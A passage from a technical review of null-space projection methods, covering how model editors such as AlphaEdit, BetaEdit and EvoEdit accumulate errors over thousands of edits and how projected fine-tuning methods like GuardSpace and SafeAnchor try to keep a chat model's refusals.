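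*Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026), a later paper on models that combine images and text, keeps to the linear argument. It applies null-space projection to a shared component, justifies the projection for each linear layer independently, and concludes that a projected update has "a limited first-order effect" on the layer's outputs for earlier tasks. The protected directions hold 99% of the old features' energy, so the part of a typical feature outside them can still be a tenth as long as the feature itself.

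### Normalization

Normalization makes every coordinate of a token's vector depend on all the others. RMSNorm, the version Llama 3 uses, divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared entries, then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. With gains of 1, it turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 0), because the mean square is ¼, and (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0). The first coordinate is 1 in both inputs, but changing the second coordinate from 0 to 1 makes the first 29% smaller after normalization.

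This effect grows with the size of the change. If a change of length a is at right angles to a vector of length r, the features it leaves untouched shrink to r/√(r² + a²) of their original size. That is 71% when the change is as long as the vector, but 99.5% when it is a tenth as long.

Normalization can also remove a change. For example, doubling the input vector leaves the output of RMSNorm the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

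RMSNorm alone doesn't take an input out of a protected span. It multiplies the whole vector by one number and then applies fixed gains, so a weighted sum of stored vectors becomes another weighted sum of their normalized versions. A projector on the linear layer immediately after RMSNorm would still protect that sum. But MLP editors change the down-projection, which comes after the activation function, so the ReLU example applies to them. The older LayerNorm usually also adds a constant bias vector, which can take the result out of the span even before the activation function.

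### The failure on Gemma-2

Gemma-2 has an extra RMSNorm between the MLP's output and the residual stream, and AlphaEdit failed badly on it. Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to the 2-billion-parameter version. Their first scores were close to zero, probably in part because the tokenizer put a start-of-text marker before each answer and the evaluation read the wrong positions. After they fixed this, the unedited model clearly preferred Paris to Berlin in their check, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.0001. The edited model still failed:

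| Test | Score | Before editing (%) | After editing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Efficacy | 12.80 | 45.25 |
| CounterFact | Specificity | 86.08 | 55.24 |
| ZsRE | Efficacy | 10.85 | 0.43 |
| ZsRE | Specificity | 12.39 | 0.50 |

As with MEND, the CounterFact figures add up to about 100% and ZsRE efficacy is close to zero. These results suggest that the model is damaged, not that nearly half the edits worked.

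Suresh and Hariharan blame the extra normalization. AlphaEdit chooses each target on the assumption that a change in the MLP's output enters the residual stream unaltered, but they suggest that the RMSNorm might rescale it. They report no experiment that tests this explanation.

If RMSNorm is applied to an MLP output of (1, 0, 0, 0) before it enters the residual stream, an edit that adds 1 to the output's second coordinate raises the stream's second coordinate by 1.41 and lowers its first by 0.59. An edit that doubles the output doesn't change the stream. The gap AlphaEdit tries to close could then stay large at each layer and lead to larger updates, which might damage the model, though nobody has shown that this happened.

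The condition PK0 = 0 doesn't depend on what comes after the edited matrix. If ΔPk is zero for a stored key k, the RMSNorm that follows receives the same vector as before and returns the same result. Suresh and Hariharan write that this extra normalization invalidates the mathematical assumptions behind null-space projection, but their explanation works better for failed edits than for failed protection.

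Other causes remain possible. The same study found that AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, for which Suresh and Hariharan offer a different explanation. Two further runs on Gemma-2 would help narrow down the cause. If MEMIT also failed, the projector would be an unlikely cause. If AlphaEdit worked once the extra normalization was included when computing each layer's share of the edit, that would support their explanation for Gemma-2.

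### Generated text

A language model generates each token based on the text so far, including its own earlier output, so changing one token changes the context for all later ones. Suppose the top two candidates for the next token have logits of 2.0 and 1.9, and the model always picks the higher. An edit that raises only the second logit by 0.05 leaves the choice unchanged, but raising it by 0.15 changes the token, and the rest of the sentence may then change too.

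The whole-network proof covers generated text only if the stored inputs also include the keys that each generated token produces. If every layer gives its original output throughout the prompt, the first new token will be the same as before, but that token then enters the model and produces keys of its own. A fixed sample of keys collected before editing, like AlphaEdit's, can't include the keys of every answer the model might write.

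Small risks also add up over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of differing from the original when all earlier tokens match, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of matching completely.

*SUIT* gives some idea of how early answers change. After 1,000 ZsRE edits with AlphaEdit, it compares answers to neighboring questions with those the model gave before editing. The table shows the percentage that kept their opening tokens exactly:

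| Model | First token | First two | First three | First four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 31.2 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| GPT-J | 94.4 | 94.1 | 50.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 30.1 | 25.0 | 22.8 | 19.5 |

Most Llama 3 answers changed at the first token, but those that kept their first three tokens usually kept the fourth. Almost no GPT-J answers changed before the third token, but nearly half of the rest changed there. Exact matching is a strict test, because an answer that begins with "The" instead of "It" counts as changed even if it states the same fact.

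These percentages can only fall as the answers get longer, so they show when answers first changed but not how much further they diverged. Many tests of editing don't measure this later divergence either, because they use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the evaluator gives the model the question together with a prescribed answer, and the model predicts every token of that answer in a single pass. Each prediction is based on the prescribed tokens before it, even where the model would have written something else.

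*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares the two ways of testing whether edits succeed. Every editing method scored lower when the model continued from its own words, and the weaker methods' scores dropped the most. The comparison covers edited facts, but errors can spread through answers about protected facts in the same way.

For protected facts, teacher forcing is useful if the prescribed answer is the one the original model gave. When the model always picks the most likely token, its freely generated text first departs from the original answer at the first token where the teacher-forced prediction differs. If later teacher-forced predictions still match the original answer but the freely generated text does not, the first changed token caused those later differences.

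## Thousands of updates in a row: how small errors accumulate

An approximate projector lets each edit slightly disturb the stored inputs, and these disturbances can add up over successive edits. After thousands of edits, the total disturbance depends on how large the updates are and how much they point in the same direction.

### How the updates add up

As long as P stays the same, the total leakage is at most √τ times the norm of the summed updates.

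Suppose an editor makes 2,000 updates, each with norm 0.1. If they all point the same way, their sum has norm 200. If they are all at right angles to each other, it has norm 0.1 × √2,000, or about 4.5. With τ = 0.02, the leakage is at most about 28 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

Even slight alignment between updates raises the limit on leakage. If every pair has a cosine of 0.01, the sum has norm 20.5 and the limit is 2.9, almost five times the limit for updates at right angles.

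An update for a single fact has the form rqᵀ, where r is the residual (the intended change in the layer's output) and q depends on the key. The inner product of two such updates is (r₁·r₂)(q₁·q₂), so two edits reinforce each other when their residuals are similar and their keys overlap.

### Growth bounds for three kinds of editor

Liu and colleagues derived limits on how fast the weights can grow. They compared history-aware editors with history-agnostic ones, which ignore earlier edits, and with their own batch-equivalent method, whose weights after each edit match a joint calculation over all the edits so far. After t edits, the norm of the weight matrix exceeds the original norm by at most:

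| Editor | Limit | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | C_r t / (2√λ_min) | Linear |
| History-aware | (C_r C_k / α)(1 + log t) | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | C_r C_k / α | Constant |

C_r and C_k are the maximum lengths of the residuals and keys, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K0K0ᵀ. Every eigenvalue of the average of kkᵀ over the keys is at least α.

The first limit grows linearly with the number of edits because each update has norm at most C_r/(2√λ_min), however long its key is. In a history-aware editor, the matrix that the formula inverts includes all the earlier keys, so it grows with the number of edits. The limit on update number s therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/s, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows like a logarithm. The batch-equivalent solution divides one sum over all the edits by another. Both sums grow in proportion to t, so t cancels and the limit does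 not grow with the number of edits.

Liu and colleagues use a layer with a single weight to show that these growth rates can occur. The weight starts at 0, K0K0ᵀ is 1, and every edit has a key and a residual of 1. The history-agnostic editor adds ½ each time, so the weight reaches 5,000 after 10,000 edits. The history-aware editor adds ½, then ⅓, then ¼, and so on, so the weight reaches about 8.8 after the same number of edits. The batch-equivalent weight after t edits is t/(t + 1), which stays below 1.

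The bounds assume that C_r, C_k and α stay fixed throughout editing. The condition on α concerns the long run, because 10,000 edit keys can't span the 14,336 dimensions of a Llama 3 key. Until the edit keys span that space, the stored keys have to supply the missing directions.

These formulas are for MEMIT, which has K0K0ᵀ in the inverse and no projector. For AlphaEdit without a history term, the same reasoning gives a limit of C_r/(2√λ) per edit, where λ is the strength of the size penalty. The limit is 0.16 C_r for λ = 10 and 158 C_r for λ = 10⁻⁵, which is consistent with the collapse that Yang and colleagues saw at small λ.

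The bounds become uninformative near collapse, so they can't predict when a model will fail. They treat C_r and C_k as constants, but Liu and colleagues point out that the lengths of the keys and residuals can grow with the weights. In their CounterFact test of MEMIT with a history term, the weight norm rose sharply and accuracy dropped sharply at around 6,000 edits. Logarithmic growth would have been barely visible, since 1 + log t rises only from 9.0 to 9.7 between 3,000 and 6,000 edits.

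Trimming each update after computing it doesn't improve these growth rates. Liu and colleagues added four such methods, including RECT and PRUNE, to a history-agnostic AlphaEdit on Llama 3. The methods delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### Solving for all the edits together

The batch-equivalent editor of Liu and colleagues keeps two running sums,

A = Σ kkᵀ + μK0K0ᵀ and B = Σ rkᵀ,

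where μ is the weight on the stored keys. The total update is Δ = BA⁻¹. When a new edit arrives, the editor adds its key to A and changes Δ by

(r − Δk)kᵀA⁻¹.

Here r is the residual in the original model, and Δk is the change that earlier edits already make to the output for the new key. Subtracting Δk leaves only the change that is still needed. In the single-weight example, the first edit raises the weight to ½. The second adds a third of the remaining ½, which brings the weight to ⅔. Without the subtraction, the first three edits would add ½, ⅓ and ¼, taking the weight past its target of 1.

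The history-aware formula would be identical to this one if it measured each residual from the current output to the same fixed target. But if the editor searches for each new target using the model as edited so far, the requested changes can stay the same size.

The result matches the joint calculation only if the keys and residuals stay fixed, so the editor takes them from a saved copy of the original weights. The edited layers must also be independent of one another, which rules out MEMIT's usual way of spreading edits across layers. The growth bounds hold without these two conditions.

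In their main tests, Liu and colleagues gave each layer its own objective and made 10,000 edits one at a time. Their MEMIT version gave these CounterFact results on Qwen3-8B, scored by the model's top prediction:

| Edits | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Specificity (%) | MMLU (%) | Weight norm, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 | 170 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 | 193 |
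| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 | 212 |

General ability hardly changed, although specificity fell by about a fifth between 1,000 and 10,000 edits. The weight norm was still rising at the end, but it grew by only 3 over the last thousand edits, compared with 7 over the second thousand.

The match with the joint calculation is exact only without rounding. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of computing the same update in single precision. Recomputing Δ from the two sums each time gave the same 91.3% efficacy as the joint calculation. Inverting A from scratch each time but adding each change to the previous weights gave 88.2%, and updating both the inverse and the weights step by step gave 81.2%. Rounding errors alone therefore lowered efficacy by up to 10 points. The least accurate version made 10,000 edits on Llama 3 in about 9 hours, compared with 18 for AlphaEdit.

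The same correction works with a projector. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3, the batch-equivalent AlphaEdit scored 92.5% on efficacy, 71.4% on paraphrases and 20.8% on specificity. GRACE, which stores edits outside the model without changing its weights, scored 100% on efficacy and 21.6% on specificity, but only 13.8% on paraphrases.

### Protecting earlier edits and refreshing the projector

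*BetaEdit* proves that adding a history term reduces the accumulated weight change, assuming that no two updates have a negative inner product. Without that assumption, the updates made without the term might cancel each other and add up to a smaller change. The history term steers each update away from the keys of earlier edits, so it may change nothing if the new edit's keys don't overlap with those. The theorem also doesn't show that the accumulated change with the term is small enough to keep the model working.

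One experiment in *BetaEdit* replaced the keys of earlier edits with keys from randomly chosen subjects. This also slowed the growth of the weights, but it clearly reduced editing performance.

The history term fails when keys overlap too much. On Llama 3, edits at the last token of the subject had an efficacy of 96.8% after 300 edits and 95.6% after 2,000. When the edits used the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", efficacy was 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. Several edits to the same subject could interfere in a similar way.

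*BetaEdit* also adds earlier edits to the projector itself, which it recomputes every 1,000 edits from

C = μK0K0ᵀ + Σ KᵢKᵢᵀ,

where Kᵢ holds the keys from round i. It keeps the directions in which C has an eigenvalue below 0.02. Because μ multiplies K0K0ᵀ, this threshold is much stricter than the same number applied to K0K0ᵀ alone. With μ = 3,000, a direction survives only if its eigenvalue in K0K0ᵀ is below about 0.000007.

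The table shows efficacy after 10,000 edits made one at a time, again scored by the top prediction:

| Model and test | MEMIT with history (%) | AlphaEdit (%) | *BetaEdit* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3, ZsRE | 93.2 | 0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 27.2 | 82.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | 0 | 88.3 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, CounterFact | 0 | 0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, ZsRE | 90.0 | 0 | 92.1 |

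The refreshed editor is the only one that still works in all six cases, but it doesn't leave neighboring facts intact. On CounterFact, its specificity fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% on Llama 3, and from 14.0% to 3.8% on Qwen3-4B.

Refreshing the projector is essential on some models. After 5,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3, *BetaEdit*'s efficacy was 89.0% with the refresh but already zero without it. The refresh made much less difference on GPT-J, where efficacy after 10,000 edits was 86.0% with it and 81.4% without it. Adding refreshed projectors to MEMIT and two related editors also kept them working for 10,000 edits. However, MEMIT with a history term and no projector scored 87.1% on Llama 3 after 5,000 edits, far better than *BetaEdit* with a fixed projector. Protecting earlier edits therefore seems to matter more in long runs than protecting the original null space.

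### A projector that loses directions with every edit

*EvoEdit* updates the projector after every batch of edits. It applies the current P to the new keys, finds perpendicular directions Q that span the result, and removes them:

P_new = P − QQᵀ.

This takes less work than decomposing the full matrix again. If the method keeps every direction in Q, later updates have no effect on the new keys. In practice it ignores directions with small singular values, so some error remains. *EvoEdit* proves that the total error in P is at most a sum that gains a term with each update. The error between two projectors can't exceed 1 anyway, so this bound is useless once the sum reaches 1.

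*EvoEdit* measures what it calls null-space drift by the norm of PKp, where Kp holds the keys of all earlier edits. This norm grew several orders of magnitude larger with AlphaEdit than with the evolving projector, which keeps it small by design. But some of that growth comes from adding columns to Kp. If every earlier key has a component of length 1 in the unprotected directions, the norm is 10 after 100 edits and 100 after 10,000. The norm measures how exposed the earlier keys are to later edits, not how much their outputs have changed.

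A second test measured the accuracy of Llama 3's outputs on the first 100 edits, both when they were new and after 2,000 edits. With AlphaEdit, accuracy fell by 53% on the edited prompts and 34% on paraphrases. With the evolving projector, it fell by 2% and 7%.

The difference was also large after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. These scores only compare the probabilities of the new and old answers:

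| Editor | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.73 | 49.24 | 51.54 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.78 | 58.27 | 51.79 |
| *EvoEdit* | 98.29 | 91.21 | 63.91 |

MEMIT's scores are what a model that ranks answers at random would get.

Protecting more keys leaves fewer directions for new edits. The Llama 3 projectors that Yang and colleagues examined started with more than 14,000 free directions out of 14,336. If each edit used up one direction, about 9,300 would remain after 5,000 edits and 4,300 after 10,000. At that point, a new key whose energy was spread evenly over all directions would keep only 30% of that energy after projection. In the single-key formula, where an edit achieves s/(1 + s) of the requested change, that fraction drops from 50% to 23% when s falls from 1 to 0.3.

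Real keys overlap, and the singular-value threshold leaves some directions open to updates, so the supply of free directions may last longer. The efficacy of 98.29% suggests that it had not run out after 10,000 edits. But as Peng and Vidal point out, the protected keys can eventually span the whole space, and the projector then blocks every update.

### AlphaEdit beyond 2,000 edits

Suresh and Hariharan tested how long AlphaEdit's protection lasts. They made edits in batches of 100 with the released code. At 2,000 edits, efficacy and specificity on CounterFact were within about 1 point of the original figures for Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On ZsRE, efficacy was within 2 points.

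They then extended the runs to 10,000 edits and added the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They tested general abilities every 1,000 edits, using the six tasks from the original study and three more, one of which covers refusals. On CounterFact, efficacy and specificity changed as follows (in percent, with efficacy first):

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 97.45 / 66.46 | 48.24 / 46.72 | 47.51 / 44.86 |
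| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.25 / 68.96 | 49.02 / 49.49 | 69.35 / 52.86 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.50 / 66.05 | 49.22 / 51.31 | 48.48 / 51.84 |
| GPT-J | 99.80 / 75.70 | 48.28 / 51.41 | 97.83 / 62.18 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the old and new answers at about chance level. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J had recovered almost completely and Llama 3 had partly recovered.

The recovery is hard to explain as a property of the method. The standard errors imply that the last column covers all 10,000 edits. Even if all of the second 5,000 edits succeeded, the first 5,000 would have to score at least 95.7% for the average to reach 97.83%. Those first edits had apparently scored 48% earlier, and it is not obvious how later edits to other facts could restore them.

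Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may become saturated at around 5,000 edits and GPT-J's weights may suit the method unusually well. But AlphaEdit's projector is fixed, so it doesn't lose directions, and saturation should get worse with more edits. The two also leave open whether the recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. A fault limited to the probability scores seems unlikely, because GPT-J's fluency score, which measures the variety of its generated text, also fell from 522 to 312 and rose to 533. If the two columns came from separate runs, a failure in the 5,000-edit run could explain both changes.

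Other tests support the long-run decline but not the dip in GPT-J. *EvoEdit* reports 66.78% efficacy for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, close to the 69.35% here. *BetaEdit* reports 95.9% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after 5,000 edits and 82.6% after 10,000. It made the edits one at a time and scored them more strictly, which should have made a collapse easier to see.

Llama 3 also lost general abilities. Its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the score fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL declined less on the general tasks, but they started from lower scores. The original tests of AlphaEdit stopped at 3,000 edits, too early to show these losses.

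The generated text was already poor after 2,000 edits. Llama 3's consistency score, which compares its text about an edited fact with reference text, was 3.44, while the original study reported 32.40. Suresh and Hariharan found a possible fault in the released code, which may mishandle longer prompts when it generates text in batches. Using standard generation on one prompt at a time appeared to fix the problem for unedited models. The edited models still wrote incoherent text, although their efficacy and specificity matched the published figures.

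This could mean that editing damages text generation in a way that probability scores miss, but Suresh and Hariharan couldn't rule out another fault in the code. A fault is more likely given the results for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model at 2,000 edits, where *EvoEdit* reports a consistency score of 32.92 for AlphaEdit and the reproduction got 1.77. But by 10,000 edits, *EvoEdit* also reports a low score for AlphaEdit on Llama 3, 4.59 compared with 33.22 for its own method. Long runs of edits therefore probably do damage text generation, even if a fault caused the low scores at 2,000 edits.

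### Stored inputs that go out of date

A long run also makes the recorded keys less accurate, because every edit can add to the upstream drift at later layers.

Suppose a later layer has the stored key (1, 0), and each edit's update to an earlier layer adds 0.001 to the second coordinate of the actual key. After 2,000 edits, the actual key is (1, 2). An update of (0, c) to the later layer is at right angles to the stored key, so the projector allows it and the calculated leakage is zero. But the update changes the output for the actual key by 2c. If each edit were equally likely to add or subtract 0.001, the second coordinate would typically be only about 0.045 from zero after 2,000 edits.

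None of the long-run methods fully solves this. *EvoEdit* and *BetaEdit* both keep the original K0, and their keys for earlier edits come from different versions of the model, one for each round of editing. Batch-equivalent editing takes every key from the original model, so the keys are consistent with one another, but from the second edited layer on they no longer match the keys that the edited model computes.

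### Unchanged outputs and later training

An update that preserves present outputs can still change later gradients. *Intrinsic-Extrinsic Coupling in Learning Dynamics* tested how such an update affects later training. It altered the final layer of a text classifier to improve its margins on older examples while keeping its outputs on a fixed set of current examples the same, up to rounding. After 32 more training steps, the altered classifier made five more correct predictions than an unaltered copy. When the later training also included saved examples from earlier tasks, the difference was zero.

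AlphaEdit largely avoids the gradient effect when it searches for a new target, because the search starts from the output of the last edited layer and its gradients pass only through the unedited layers above. The effect matters more when a developer alternates between editing and fine-tuning the earlier layers.

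## Fine-tuning a model while trying to keep its refusals

Training a chat model on harmless material, such as math problems, can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Developers can try to prevent this by projecting the weight updates onto a null space, much as AlphaEdit does when it edits a fact. This helps a great deal in published tests, but the argument behind it covers only one layer's outputs on stored prompts.

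### What differs from editing a fact

AlphaEdit changes about five matrices and computes each change with a formula. Fine-tuning usually changes many more matrices, in small steps. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trains adapters on four attention matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, or 128 in all. Each new subject takes about 940 steps, so leakage and drift have many more chances to build up.

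A refusal also spans many tokens, whereas an edited fact depends mainly on the key at one token. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Protecting those tokens may therefore preserve most refusals, but a small change to them can turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

### Projecting a low-rank adapter

LoRA trains a product BA, in which A reduces the key to a few numbers and B turns these into a change in the layer's output. Placing the projector P on A's input side makes the layer's weight matrix W + BAP. For a stored key k, Pk is zero, so the adapter adds nothing to the output, whatever values A and B take during training. The developer can add BAP to W afterwards.

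Projecting only the training steps of A would not be enough, because LoRA normally starts with a random A. Suppose the stored key k is (1, 1) and A starts as (1, 0). The projected steps move A only along (1, −1), so Ak stays at 1, and once B has grown to b, the adapter adds b to the output for k. If the adapter computes BAP instead of BA, AP starts as (½, −½), and the adapter adds zero to the output for k whatever the value of b.

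The projection does not constrain parameters trained outside the projected product. Standard LoRA trains only the adapters, so giving each adapter its own projector constrains everything that changes.

### How GuardSpace works

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, combine such a projector with a special starting point for the adapters. They call the method GuardSpace. To find the starting point, they run 520 harmful prompts through the original model and record each linear layer's inputs at every token as the columns of a matrix X. With C = XXᵀ, they decompose WC into UΣVᵀ and multiply by C⁻¹ to recover W as a sum of components:

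W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀC⁻¹.

Components with a large σᵢ matter most for the outputs on harmful prompts, so they stay frozen. The 128 components with the smallest σᵢ become the initial B and A.

The projector comes from a second set of 520 prompts, whose inputs play the role of K0. P keeps the eigenvectors of K0K0ᵀ with an eigenvalue of zero. The frozen weights become W′ = W − BAP, so the model initially behaves as before. If training turns B and A into B\* and A\*, then

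(W′ + B\*A\*P)K0 = W′K0 = WK0.

C⁻¹ exists only if C has no zero eigenvalues, but the projector blocks every update unless C has some. Zhang and colleagues add a small amount to C's diagonal when necessary to make it invertible. For the projector, 520 prompts of ten tokens each give 5,200 columns, while most layer inputs in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 components, so the exact null space probably contains only the zero vector in many layers. Since the adapters did learn, the code presumably treats small eigenvalues as zero, although the method section gives no threshold.

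There are probably many such eigenvalues. In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama 2's activations on harmful prompts paired with refusals and found that a few directions held most of the energy.

GuardSpace refers to "each linear layer" but doesn't list which matrices received adapters. An earlier version, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), specifies that the LoRA baseline changed only the query and value matrices in attention, with A reducing each key to 8 numbers. GuardSpace reduces each key to 128, so comparisons with that baseline don't isolate the projector's effect.

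### Results with and without the projector

In most of the GuardSpace experiments, 10% of the training examples are unsafe. One experiment also includes a run with only harmless math problems, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. A classifier then judged Llama 2's answers to new harmful prompts:

| Model | Harmful answers (%) | Math accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 24.6 |
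| AsFT | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 26.0 |

AsFT penalizes updates that depart from the direction in which safety training moved the weights, without using a null-space projector. On harmless data, it kept the model about as safe as GuardSpace did, but with lower math accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test of 250 prompts, which would mean the two methods differ by one answer. The 2025 version also lists the original model at 2.4% instead of 4.4%, so it is unclear whether GuardSpace made the model safer than the original.

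To measure the contribution of each part, Zhang and colleagues removed them separately, using the training data with 10% unsafe examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training on math or on sorting news articles by topic:

| Version | Llama 2, math | Llama 2, news | Mistral, math | Mistral, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 56.0 | 17.6 | 60.0 | 54.8 |
| Special starting point only | 52.0 | 58.8 | 61.6 | 57.6 |
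| Projector only | 5.2 | 6.0 | 14.8 | 16.4 |
| Both | 3.6 | 2.4 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

The projector accounts for nearly all the protection. Adding it to the special starting point lowered Llama 2's math accuracy only from 28.6% to 28.0%, so it doesn't work simply by preventing the model from learning. The drop was larger on news, from 91.7% to 85.6%.

This effect is far larger than the one Yang and colleagues found when they switched off AlphaEdit's projector, perhaps because AlphaEdit's size penalty already limits its updates. But Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on harmless data, where LoRA and GuardSpace differ by only 6 points.

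### Which premises GuardSpace meets

The equation for GuardSpace concerns a single layer. Extending it to the whole model's refusals requires all four premises of the whole-network proof:

| Premise | Status in GuardSpace |
|---|---|
| The null space is exact | Assumed, but unlikely with this many tokens |
| Every trained parameter is constrained | Met if each adapter has a projector and everything else is frozen |
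| The input and its full context are stored | Met for the recorded prompts, but not for new prompts or the model's own answers |
| The stored inputs describe the current network | True at the start, then only while leakage stays negligible |

Zhang and colleagues rely on the stored prompts being varied enough for the protection to extend to new ones. When they built the projector from 120 prompts, the model gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time, compared with 4.4% for 220 prompts and 3.6% for 520. The equation holds for all three sets, so it can't explain the difference. A larger set presumably covers more of the directions that new harmful prompts use.

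Zhang and colleagues recorded only the prompts, so even on a stored prompt, exact projection would guarantee only the first token of the answer. Including the tokens of the original model's refusals, as Kim and colleagues do for their own method, would extend the protection further into the answer.

The main experiments don't measure drift across layers, but Zhang and colleagues did track the model's behavior during training. With the projector, harmful answers stayed rare for all eight epochs (passes through the training data), while without it they exceeded 20% after six or seven. The keys may have hardly moved, or they may have moved in ways that didn't affect refusals. Running the stored prompts through the model after each epoch and comparing every layer's inputs with K0 would show which happened.

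### Whether refusals have directions of their own

Many safety methods assume that a model's safe behavior occupies its own set of directions, which fine-tuning can avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They found the main directions of the difference between each model's weights before and after safety training. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either math or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions.

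The math update and the harmful update had about the same share of their energy in these directions. Compared with random directions, these directions made the math update better at math and the harmful update more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions strongly affect behavior in general and are not specific to safety.

Their formula restricts the output side of each update, whereas GuardSpace restricts the input side, so a second test is more relevant here. They compared the model's hidden states on math prompts and on two sets of harmful prompts. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the main directions for two sets, with k₁ and k₂ columns, the overlap is

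‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which runs from 0 to 1. In some cases, harmful prompts overlapped more with math prompts than with the other harmful set.

GuardSpace's equation doesn't require separate directions for safety, because P blocks every direction that the stored prompts occupy, whatever its purpose. Overlap limits the adapter more, since it can't respond to the blocked directions that math prompts also use. The math results suggest that the remaining directions were enough for that task.

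High overlap also doesn't rule out a small separate component. If two sets have 50 main directions each and share 49, the overlap is 0.98, but the one they don't share could control refusals. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single direction in the activations largely determined whether a model refused.

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, reach the opposite conclusion, that safety occupies a few directions that stay stable during fine-tuning and are isolated from general abilities. They extract a safety component from the weights and add it back after fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 trained to classify news, this raised refusals on one set of harmful prompts from 4% to 100%, while accuracy fell only from 86% to 85%. The result shows that refusals can be restored with little loss of accuracy on one task, which isn't enough to establish that the directions are isolated from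 general abilities.

The choice of coordinates may explain part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues froze the 10% of Llama 2's weights that mattered most for safety and then fine-tuned the rest. The average rate of harmful answers over four kinds of test was 34.0%, compared with 53.8% when nothing was frozen. When they first rewrote the weights in terms of the main directions of the activations on safety examples, freezing 10% lowered the rate to 14.7%. Safety seems to be spread over many individual weights but more concentrated along suitable directions, even if other abilities use those directions too.

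### Losses over several rounds of fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on five subjects in turn. After each one, they computed a safety score that averages refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and lack of social bias:

| After training on | LoRA | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
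| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor slows the decline to about 2 points per subject. It projects gradients rather than inputs, so its protection would hold only to first order even if the projection were exact. Using 500 safety examples, it finds the directions in which changing the adapter would most affect the model's answers. About eight directions per layer account for 90% of this effect, although the adapter for a query matrix has 131,072 parameters. SafeAnchor then removes most of the update's component in those directions. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers to the safety examples, and retrains on those examples if a test shows that the model has lost too many refusals.

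After three subjects, strict projection alone raised the safety score from 43.6 to 79.6. A looser version that lets some of the blocked component through scored higher, at 82.4, which is hard to explain if the projection is what protects safety. The rest of the method brought the score to 85.2.

SafeAnchor recomputes its protected directions after every subject, and without this step the score was 80.1. The directions move during training, and after three subjects their average cosine with the originals was 0.82. An update at right angles to an old direction can therefore have up to 57% of its length along the new one, since √(1 − 0.82²) ≈ 0.57. An outdated K0 has the same problem, although the directions SafeAnchor protects are gradient directions.

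Guo and colleagues acknowledge that changes to shared representations may still affect safety through nonlinear paths and build up from one subject to the next. They therefore monitor refusals, but they don't measure how much each layer's inputs drift.

### When a method works without its guarantee

A developer could reply that these failures don't matter if the fine-tuned model still refuses. It may still refuse, because the four premises are sufficient for preserving refusals but not necessary. Keys can shift without changing the model's answer, and a projector that covers most of what harmful prompts have in common may protect many prompts outside the stored set.

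Testing this reply requires several training runs on harmless data, and harmful test prompts of kinds not used to build P. The runs should use the same adapters with P, without it, and with a random projector that removes the same number of directions. If P preserves more refusals than the random projector at the same task accuracy, the stored prompts do more than limit learning in general. If refusals survive even though the keys have drifted far from K0, the whole-network proof does not explain why the method works.

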